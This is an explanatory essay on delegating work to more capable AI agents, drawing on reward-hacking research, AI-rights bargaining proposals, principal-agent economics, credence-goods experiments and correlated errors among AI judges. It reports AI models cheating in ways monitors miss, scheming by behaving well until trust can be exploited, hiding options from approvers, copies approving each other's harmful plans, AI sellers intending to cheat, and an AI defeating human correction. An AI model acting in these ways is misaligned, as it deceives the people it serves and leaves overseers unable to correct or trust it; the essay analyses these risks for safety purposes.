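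Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, may help to explain when that happens. It introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work across many kinds of task. A trick for one type of spreadsheet helps only on that type, while asking what the grader wants can help on any task. Honesty and care also work across many tasks, though, so variety alone does not determine which general trait becomes more common.

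Punishing a model for cheating during training penalizes only the cheating that somebody detects. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that penalties can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, so a monitor that worked early in training may fail later. They instead confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and remove that set after training. This also prevented some cheating that the monitors could not detect, although the experiments used only small models and simple monitors. Courts have no equivalent method, because they cannot remove what a convicted fraudster learned from committing the fraud.

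The improvements Jagadeesh and colleagues report could come from better dispositions or from a better sense of what graders like, since either would raise scores on most tests. The resistance to later harmful training somewhat favours better dispositions, because a model that only sought reward should have adapted readily to the new rewards. Running Højmark and colleagues' test on a model trained this way would check this more directly.

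### Offering AI systems a bargain

If training leaves an AI with aims of its own, an approver might give it something to lose. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein proposed this in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They consider the case of AI systems that are as able as people but have goals that people do not share. Such an AI could own nothing, make no contracts and be switched off at any time, so peace would offer it little. Humans would know this and have reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to mutual attack.

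Their remedy is to let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as companies do. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades, and whichever side attacked would lose the gains from future trade. In their view, a right not to suffer needless harm would discourage attacks much less, because it creates no trade. In the earlier example, an AI without these economic rights gains 0 per period from cooperation, so it would take a one-time gain of 10 however much weight it gave the future. If trade brings it 2 per period, a weight of 0.83 is enough to make it forgo that gain.

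Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* makes a more modest proposal that would not need new laws. Some unwanted aims may take very few resources to satisfy. If a model mainly wants a high score, its developers can provide one, and withhold it if they notice dangerous behaviour. The AI would then gain less from overpowering its developers and have more reason to reveal what it wants. Any good motives it has might also have more influence on its behaviour once the unwanted aims were satisfied. Redwood Research adds that people might have moral obligations to the AI.

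Both proposals depend on the AI believing the offer. A developer can delete a model, retrain it to want something else or deceive it about whether a payment took place. Højmark and colleagues' method is to plant false beliefs in models, and an AI that knows of such research has reason to doubt any promise it reads. Legal rights would make promises more credible than a company's word alone, but only if an AI could learn of a breach and take it to court.

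Withholding a reward, like any penalty, deters only behavior the developer is likely to notice. A reward that is easy to provide may be enough for a model that seeks high scores, but no reward would ever be enough for an AI that always seeks more of something.

It is also unclear who the other party to a contract would be, because a contract with one copy of a model might have no effect on a second copy, and the next version may have different aims. If developers reward models for revealing unwanted aims, training could favour models that invent them. Oliver's objection also applies to property rights, because an AI with its own account has a reason to steer a user's business towards that account.

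Salib and Goldstein could reply that an AI with the wrong aims already has a conflict of interest, and that trade only makes it manageable. That is a fair answer for such an AI, but granting the same rights to every AI could give well-behaved ones interests they did not have before. The bargain also has to be enforceable against the AI. Fines work on a supplier because it cannot ignore the court, but a contract offers much less protection against an agent powerful enough to take what it would otherwise have to buy.

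## When the agent is more capable than the approver

An agent can be more capable than its approver by knowing more about the situation, by being able to do things the approver has never thought of, or by being able to overpower the approver. The hospital's project manager might know that the backup drives are slow when the director doesn't. The manager might also know of a fifth supplier, so that the plan allows versions the director never considered. Or the manager might hold the only administrator password, so that the director's order to stop has no effect. A good briefing would tell the director about the drives, but she can't ask about a supplier she has never heard of, and a briefing wouldn't give her the power to stop the manager.

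Armies and businesses built their safeguards mainly for agents who know more than the approver, usually about only part of the problem. A subordinate sees the local ground, while the commander sees the whole operation. A contractor knows its own costs, while the buyer knows what the work is worth. Both sides therefore gain from consulting each other.

Suppose a change of plan works only if the judgments of the local ground and of the effect on neighbouring units are both correct. The subordinate is right about the ground 90% of the time and about the neighbours 60% of the time, while the commander is right about the ground 60% of the time and about the neighbours 90% of the time. If mistakes on the two questions are independent, either person alone gets both right 54% of the time. If the subordinate judges the ground and the commander judges the effect on the neighbours, they get both right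 81% of the time.

Now suppose an agent is right about each of the two judgments 95% of the time. It gets both right 90% of the time on its own, but only 86% of the time if the commander takes over the judgment about neighbouring units. Consulting the commander used to add 27 successful decisions in every hundred, but now it removes almost five. The commander may still want to review the agent's decisions in case its aims are different, but if the aims are the same, can no longer expect the review to improve them. For much the same reason, the robot in the off-switch game defers less as it becomes more capable.

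### Do more capable agents cause bigger losses?

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how people could gradually lose the ability to steer society as AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure and some come to seek influence. The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this fear has no support in the large body of research on agents. That research covers agency rents, the extra earnings an agent can get because others can't see everything it knows and does.

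Hanson finds it plausible that losses from imperfect delegation grow roughly in proportion to the value of the agent's work. If an AI raises the value of a project from 100 to 200, and the loss doubles from 10 to 20, the approver ends up with 180 instead of 90.

Hanson also notes that researchers have found several factors that make delegation harder, including agents who can hide more, noisier results, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can easily coordinate, but intelligence is not one of them. The standard models assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses in these models are typically modest. Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs help to run a kingdom. He thinks it is far from obvious that the child does worse by choosing more capable advisers.

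Hanson assumes all else is equal, but greater capability tends to change other factors on his list. An agent that works faster and in more complicated ways leaves more of its work unseen, even if it hides nothing on purpose. An agent that does the job far better than anyone else is hard to replace. And thousands of copies of one AI model can probably coordinate more easily than thousands of employees. The research therefore gives some reason to expect larger losses from more capable AI, though not a catastrophe.

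Stuart Armstrong, who studies AI risk, answered Hanson with examples of real child rulers in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. Richard III, the official protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his main administrator deposed him. Economists mostly study agents whom strong institutions will punish for gross betrayal. Armstrong concludes that Hanson's argument depends entirely on institutions or rivals being able to stop an AI from abusing its position.

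A few deposed kings don't show how often advisers betray young rulers. One commenter pointed out that the useful comparison is between how often advisers depose child rulers and how often they depose adult ones, but nobody in the exchange had those figures. Armstrong, however, only needs to show that such betrayals happen and that economic models leave them out. Asking about the average ruler, as Hanson does, can also obscure a rare disaster. If more capable advisers improve 99 reigns by 1 point each and worsen one by 200, rulers lose about 1 point on average, even though 99 in 100 are better off.

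Another answer to Armstrong is that people would stop using AI agents they could not hold to an agreement, leaving only agents they could control. This works only if people discover the problem while they can still stop. An agent that plans to break an agreement has every reason to behave well until it is too late to stop it, as a regent planning a coup does.

The disagreement also concerns what the economic models cover. Two researchers searched the literature in 2020 and asked several contract theorists for help, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. They also noted that the vast majority of models assume the principal knows every action open to the agent. Such models can't show that unknown actions are harmless, because they exclude them. Perfect rationality also means little in these models, because an agent who can only work or shirk has little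 use for superior intelligence.

Christiano told the two researchers that he expected AI systems to earn ordinary agency rents, not unusually large ones, and later use what they had accumulated to gain influence in ways that leave people worse off. Economic models estimate how much an agent can take from a task, but not what it does with the proceeds.

Hanson replied that real approvers are surely often unaware of what their agents can do. He argued that if models that leave out this unawareness had failed to explain a large part of real agency problems, economists would have had ample opportunity to write better ones. The economists the two researchers consulted doubted that much could be learned from better models, because the conclusions follow almost directly from assuming that the approver has overlooked something. Hanson answered that supply and demand is also a simple model, and it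 is useful.

He is right that unawareness is common in ordinary life. But human agents have similar abilities, so a buyer who has never thought of a particular trick can usually hire someone who has. Ordinary life is therefore a weaker guide to dealing with an agent whose options no human has thought of.

### When the approver doesn't know what is possible

Economists have since modeled other agents who know about possibilities the principal has overlooked. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, study a buyer who has not thought of every cost a contractor might have. If the buyer has overlooked only high costs, a contractor with high costs will reveal them, because otherwise it would get no acceptable offer. But if the buyer has overlooked only low costs, no contractor reveals them, because each would look worse once the buyer knew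 the work could be cheaper. An approver is therefore much more likely to hear about overlooked difficulties than about overlooked ways to make the job easier.

*Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (Deng and Li, 2026) models an agent that chooses which of its possible actions to reveal to a buyer, who doesn't suspect that any are missing. Suppose a job is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the agent 30. If the buyer can't check costs, the agent can claim that the job costs 100. The buyer then pays 100, and the agent keeps the whole surplus of 70. If the buyer can check costs, the agent can still secure at least 1/e of the surplus, or about 26 of the 70, by choosing carefully which methods to reveal, and the buyer's share can be very small.

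An agent can also win more freedom by hiding options. In *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, Auster and Pavoni (2024) find conditions under which an agent does best to leave the approver unaware of relevant options. According to Francetich and Schipper's summary, the agent reveals only extreme options. For example, if the hospital's manager mentions only a one-week trial and a six-month trial, the director may prefer to leave the length to the manager. But Auster and Pavoni also find that if the parties can renegotiate, an approver with limited awareness accepts many of the agent's later proposals, which benefits both of them.

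None of these models describes a catastrophe. In Deng and Li's model, the buyer can at worst gain nothing, because no outcome is worth less than zero and the buyer never pays more than the job seems to be worth. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) helps show how much depends on such limits. Carroll's principal knows some of the agent's actions, realizes that others may exist, and wants the best guarantee against the worst of them. Paying the agent a fixed share of the output provides that guarantee.

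Suppose the agent gets one-third of the output, and one of the known actions would earn it 400 on average after its costs. The agent will choose an unknown action only if that action also earns it at least 400. The principal's share is twice the agent's, so she gets at least 800 on average. This supports Hanson, because that minimum holds however many actions the agent can think of that the principal can't.

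But Carroll's model assumes that output can't fall below zero and that the agent never has to pay anything back. Suppose instead that an unknown action produces 3,000 half the time and loses 10,000 the other half, and costs the agent nothing. The agent receives 1,000 or nothing, an average of 500, which is better than 400. The principal gets 2,000 or loses 10,000, an average loss of 4,000. When the agent shares the gains but not the losses, an option the approver never thought of can leave her with a large loss. The guarantee also depends on the agent wanting its share, and an AI may not want it.

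*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that economists' tools fit teams in which one AI hands out subtasks to others. Each subordinate AI sees information that the supervisor doesn't, and experiments have found models pursuing goals that nobody assigned them. The paper describes scheming, the covert pursuit of such goals, in economic terms. An AI that is secretly working against its principal now is taking a hidden action, which calls for better monitoring. If it instead behaves well to gain trust that it can exploit later, it is hiding its type, which calls for better tests before deployment.

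These distinctions help an approver choose between remedies. But the remedies require someone who can set the rules and make the agent follow them, and Armstrong doubted that anyone could. Rauba and colleagues also concede that what a contract with an AI would be is unclear.

The difference in knowledge can cause harm even when the agent has the right aims. LaCroix (2026) points out in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that a human agent with exactly the same incentives as the principal can still act against the principal's wishes, because the two have different information. A very capable AI that wanted only what the hospital director wants might still choose a version of the plan that she would have refused, and she might be unable to tell whether it was right.

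### When the agent is the expert

People already rely on agents who know much more than they do. A patient often can't tell whether an operation was necessary, and a client can't tell whether a better lawyer would have won the case. A driver may know that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. Economists call a service a credence good when the customer can see how things turned out but can't judge whether the service was the right one.

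Experts sometimes exploit this. A Swiss study found that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. In Japan, many doctors also sell the drugs they prescribe, and the profit they make on each drug influences what they prescribe.

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested which safeguards help in a laboratory market with 936 students. Each customer was equally likely to have a small or a large problem and didn't know which. The seller found out, chose a treatment and charged for it. A small treatment cost the seller 2 and solved only small problems, while a large one cost 6 and solved both. A solved problem was worth 10 to the customer. Anyone who didn't trade got 1.6. A seller who charged 8 for a large treatment but provided a small one would earn 6 instead of 2.

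The researchers tried four safeguards in every combination, which made 16 versions of the market:

- Under liability, the seller had to provide a treatment that solved the problem.
- Under verifiability, the seller could charge only for the treatment actually provided.
- With reputation, customers could recognize sellers they had dealt with before.
- With competition, customers could choose among four sellers.

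Each version ran for 16 rounds. The table gives the share of the possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers achieved.

| Rules for sellers | No reputation or competition | Reputation | Competition | Reputation and competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability or verifiability | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Liability and verifiability | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

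In the market with no safeguards, sellers undertreated 53% of the customers with a large problem. On average, these customers would have done better to stay out of the market. Even so, 27% of the sellers provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds, though only their own scruples required it.

Economic theory predicted that verifiability would work as well as liability, because sellers would choose prices that earned them the same profit on either treatment. Sellers did this only about 4% of the time. The most common prices were 6 for a small treatment and 8 for a large one, so sellers earned 4 on the small treatment and 2 on the large one. A seller with those prices could bill honestly and still gain by providing the small treatment to a customer who needed the large one. Similarly, an accurate log of an AI agent's actions doesn't guarantee that the agent chose the right ones.

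Prices do not fully explain the failure. Even sellers who earned the same on both treatments provided the large one unnecessarily in up to 40% of cases. Dulleck and colleagues think the deeper reason is that sellers differ in how they feel about their customers' earnings. At prices of 4 and 8, for example, a seller earns 2 from either treatment. A generous seller will provide the right treatment, but one who dislikes earning less than the customer can cut the customer's gain from 6 to 2 by providing an unnecessary large treatment.

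The results support the claim that liability mattered most, but verifiability sometimes helped. Where customers had both reputation and competition, efficiency rose from 14% to 46% when verifiability was added. Reputation might also work better outside the experiment. Customers in the experiment saw only their own past dealings, and a customer with a small problem could not catch a seller who gave everyone the small treatment.

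The meaning of liability matters more for AI. In the experiment, the rules gave liable sellers no way to leave a problem unsolved, so liability there was closer to a technical control than to a legal penalty. Dulleck and colleagues note that real liability is harder to impose, because a court may be unable to establish whether a patient is still in pain, and the result of treatment also depends on what the patient does.

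*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) ran similar markets with language models. When AI systems played both sides without liability, they completed no successful trades. The AI sellers set aggressive prices and consistently intended to cheat, and the AI customers didn't trust them. With human customers, AI sellers generally lowered efficiency but kept more of the gains.

AI also made one new safeguard possible. In some versions, human sellers could hand their decisions to an AI and choose its objective. Many told it to maximize the total gain, and when customers could see this choice, those sellers took business from the selfish ones. These markets were more efficient than markets with only humans, but the gains disappeared when customers could not see the objective. Nobody can read a surgeon's objective before an operation, so being able to see an AI's is a real advantage,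 but a customer also needs to know that the AI follows it. The models Erlei tested are now old, and newer ones might cheat more or less often.

### Which supports could people rebuild for AI?

The kind of liability that worked in the laboratory is available for AI wherever someone can test whether the problem is solved. For example, if the hospital keeps its old system until every record opens correctly on the new one, the records are protected even against methods the director has never thought of. Without such a test, the hospital can at most sue the company behind the AI.

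Licensing is harder to copy for AI. People can trust a medical licence because the examiners are doctors, who can judge another doctor's work. If an AI is better than any human examiner, people can examine it directly only on tasks whose answers they can check. Surgeons also change slowly after they pass, whereas a developer can change a model overnight, so each version would need its own examination. And an AI that hides its type, in Rauba and colleagues' sense, would behave well in the examination to get the licence.

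Patients can protect themselves by having one doctor diagnose a problem and another treat it, an arrangement included in Balafoutas and Kerschbamer's (2020) review of research on credence goods. A doctor who won't perform the operation earns nothing by recommending it. An approver could ask one AI what needs doing and have another do it. But this removes only the adviser's stake in getting the work. If both systems prefer fast versions of the hospital's plan, the adviser will still recommend one.

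Rival experts can reveal options the approver doesn't know about. The contractor in Francetich and Schipper's model keeps quiet about a cheaper method, but a competitor who could win the job with it has a reason to mention it. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) describes a procedure for drawing out such options, in which a mediator collects the possibilities each participant has thought of, tells everyone about them, and lets participants revise their reports until nobody has anything to add. In an auction for a contract, the procedure leads to an efficient result.

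Competition did much less in Dulleck and colleagues' experiment. It lowered prices, but without liability or verifiability it did not make the market more efficient, because customers could compare prices but not the quality of treatment. Two AI systems that compete for a director's approval might likewise compete to write the more convincing plan. Competition helps when the director can check a claim once someone has made it. She may not have noticed a fault in the backup method, but if a rival system points it out, she can have someone test the backup.

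### Are AI second opinions independent?

A second doctor is useful because she probably won't make the same mistake as the first. AI systems' mistakes are much less likely to differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much this matters when several AI models judge the same work. Across ten judges, the average correlation between the errors of any two was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. The ten judges together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula gives the same answer. If n judges have an average correlation of r, they are worth

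n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges.

| AI judges, with a correlation of 0.21 | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 4.6 |
| Any number | Fewer than 4.8 |

An approver who can run a thousand AI advisers therefore gains very little over one who runs a hundred. Hossain and colleagues found an even stronger correlation among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies, so buying from several developers helps less than one might hope. Using another kind of system may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and models built specifically for making judgments tended to make mistakes in the same places. Part of the overlap might come from the human answers used as the standard, since human raters also disagree.

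Shared errors matter more as advisers improve. Suppose two advisers each wrongly approve 20% of bad plans. Both approve 4% of bad plans if their errors are independent, and 8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.25. If each wrongly approves only 1%, both approve 1 bad plan in 10,000 with independent errors, and about 26 in 10,000 with the same correlation. The approver still gains from better advisers, but an approver who assumes their errors are independent will underestimate the chance that both approve a bad plan by a factor of 26 instead of 2.

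Agreement between two AI overseers can't show whether both are right or both have made the same mistake. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports an attempt to address this problem with probes, which read a model's internal activity instead of its answers. Probes cut the share of false claims that both overseers accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers.

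The approver can at least measure the advisers' shared errors by planting faults and counting how often the advisers miss the same ones. If two cheap advisers nearly always miss the same faults, the money is better spent on a human specialist or a direct test of the result.

Shared aims are harder to detect. If two copies of a model both prefer a harmful version of a plan, each could approve the other's proposal without communicating. They might also report every fault planted to test them, because they gain nothing by hiding those faults. Hanson lists easy coordination between agents among the things that make delegation harder, and agents with identical aims barely need to coordinate.

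The supports that work in human cases also depend on force. A medical board can bar a surgeon who is more skilled than any of its members, because the courts will uphold the decision and the surgeon can't defy them. Edward V had no such protection against Richard III. If an AI could defeat every human attempt to correct it, only other AI systems could enforce a decision against it, and people would depend on those systems to take their side.
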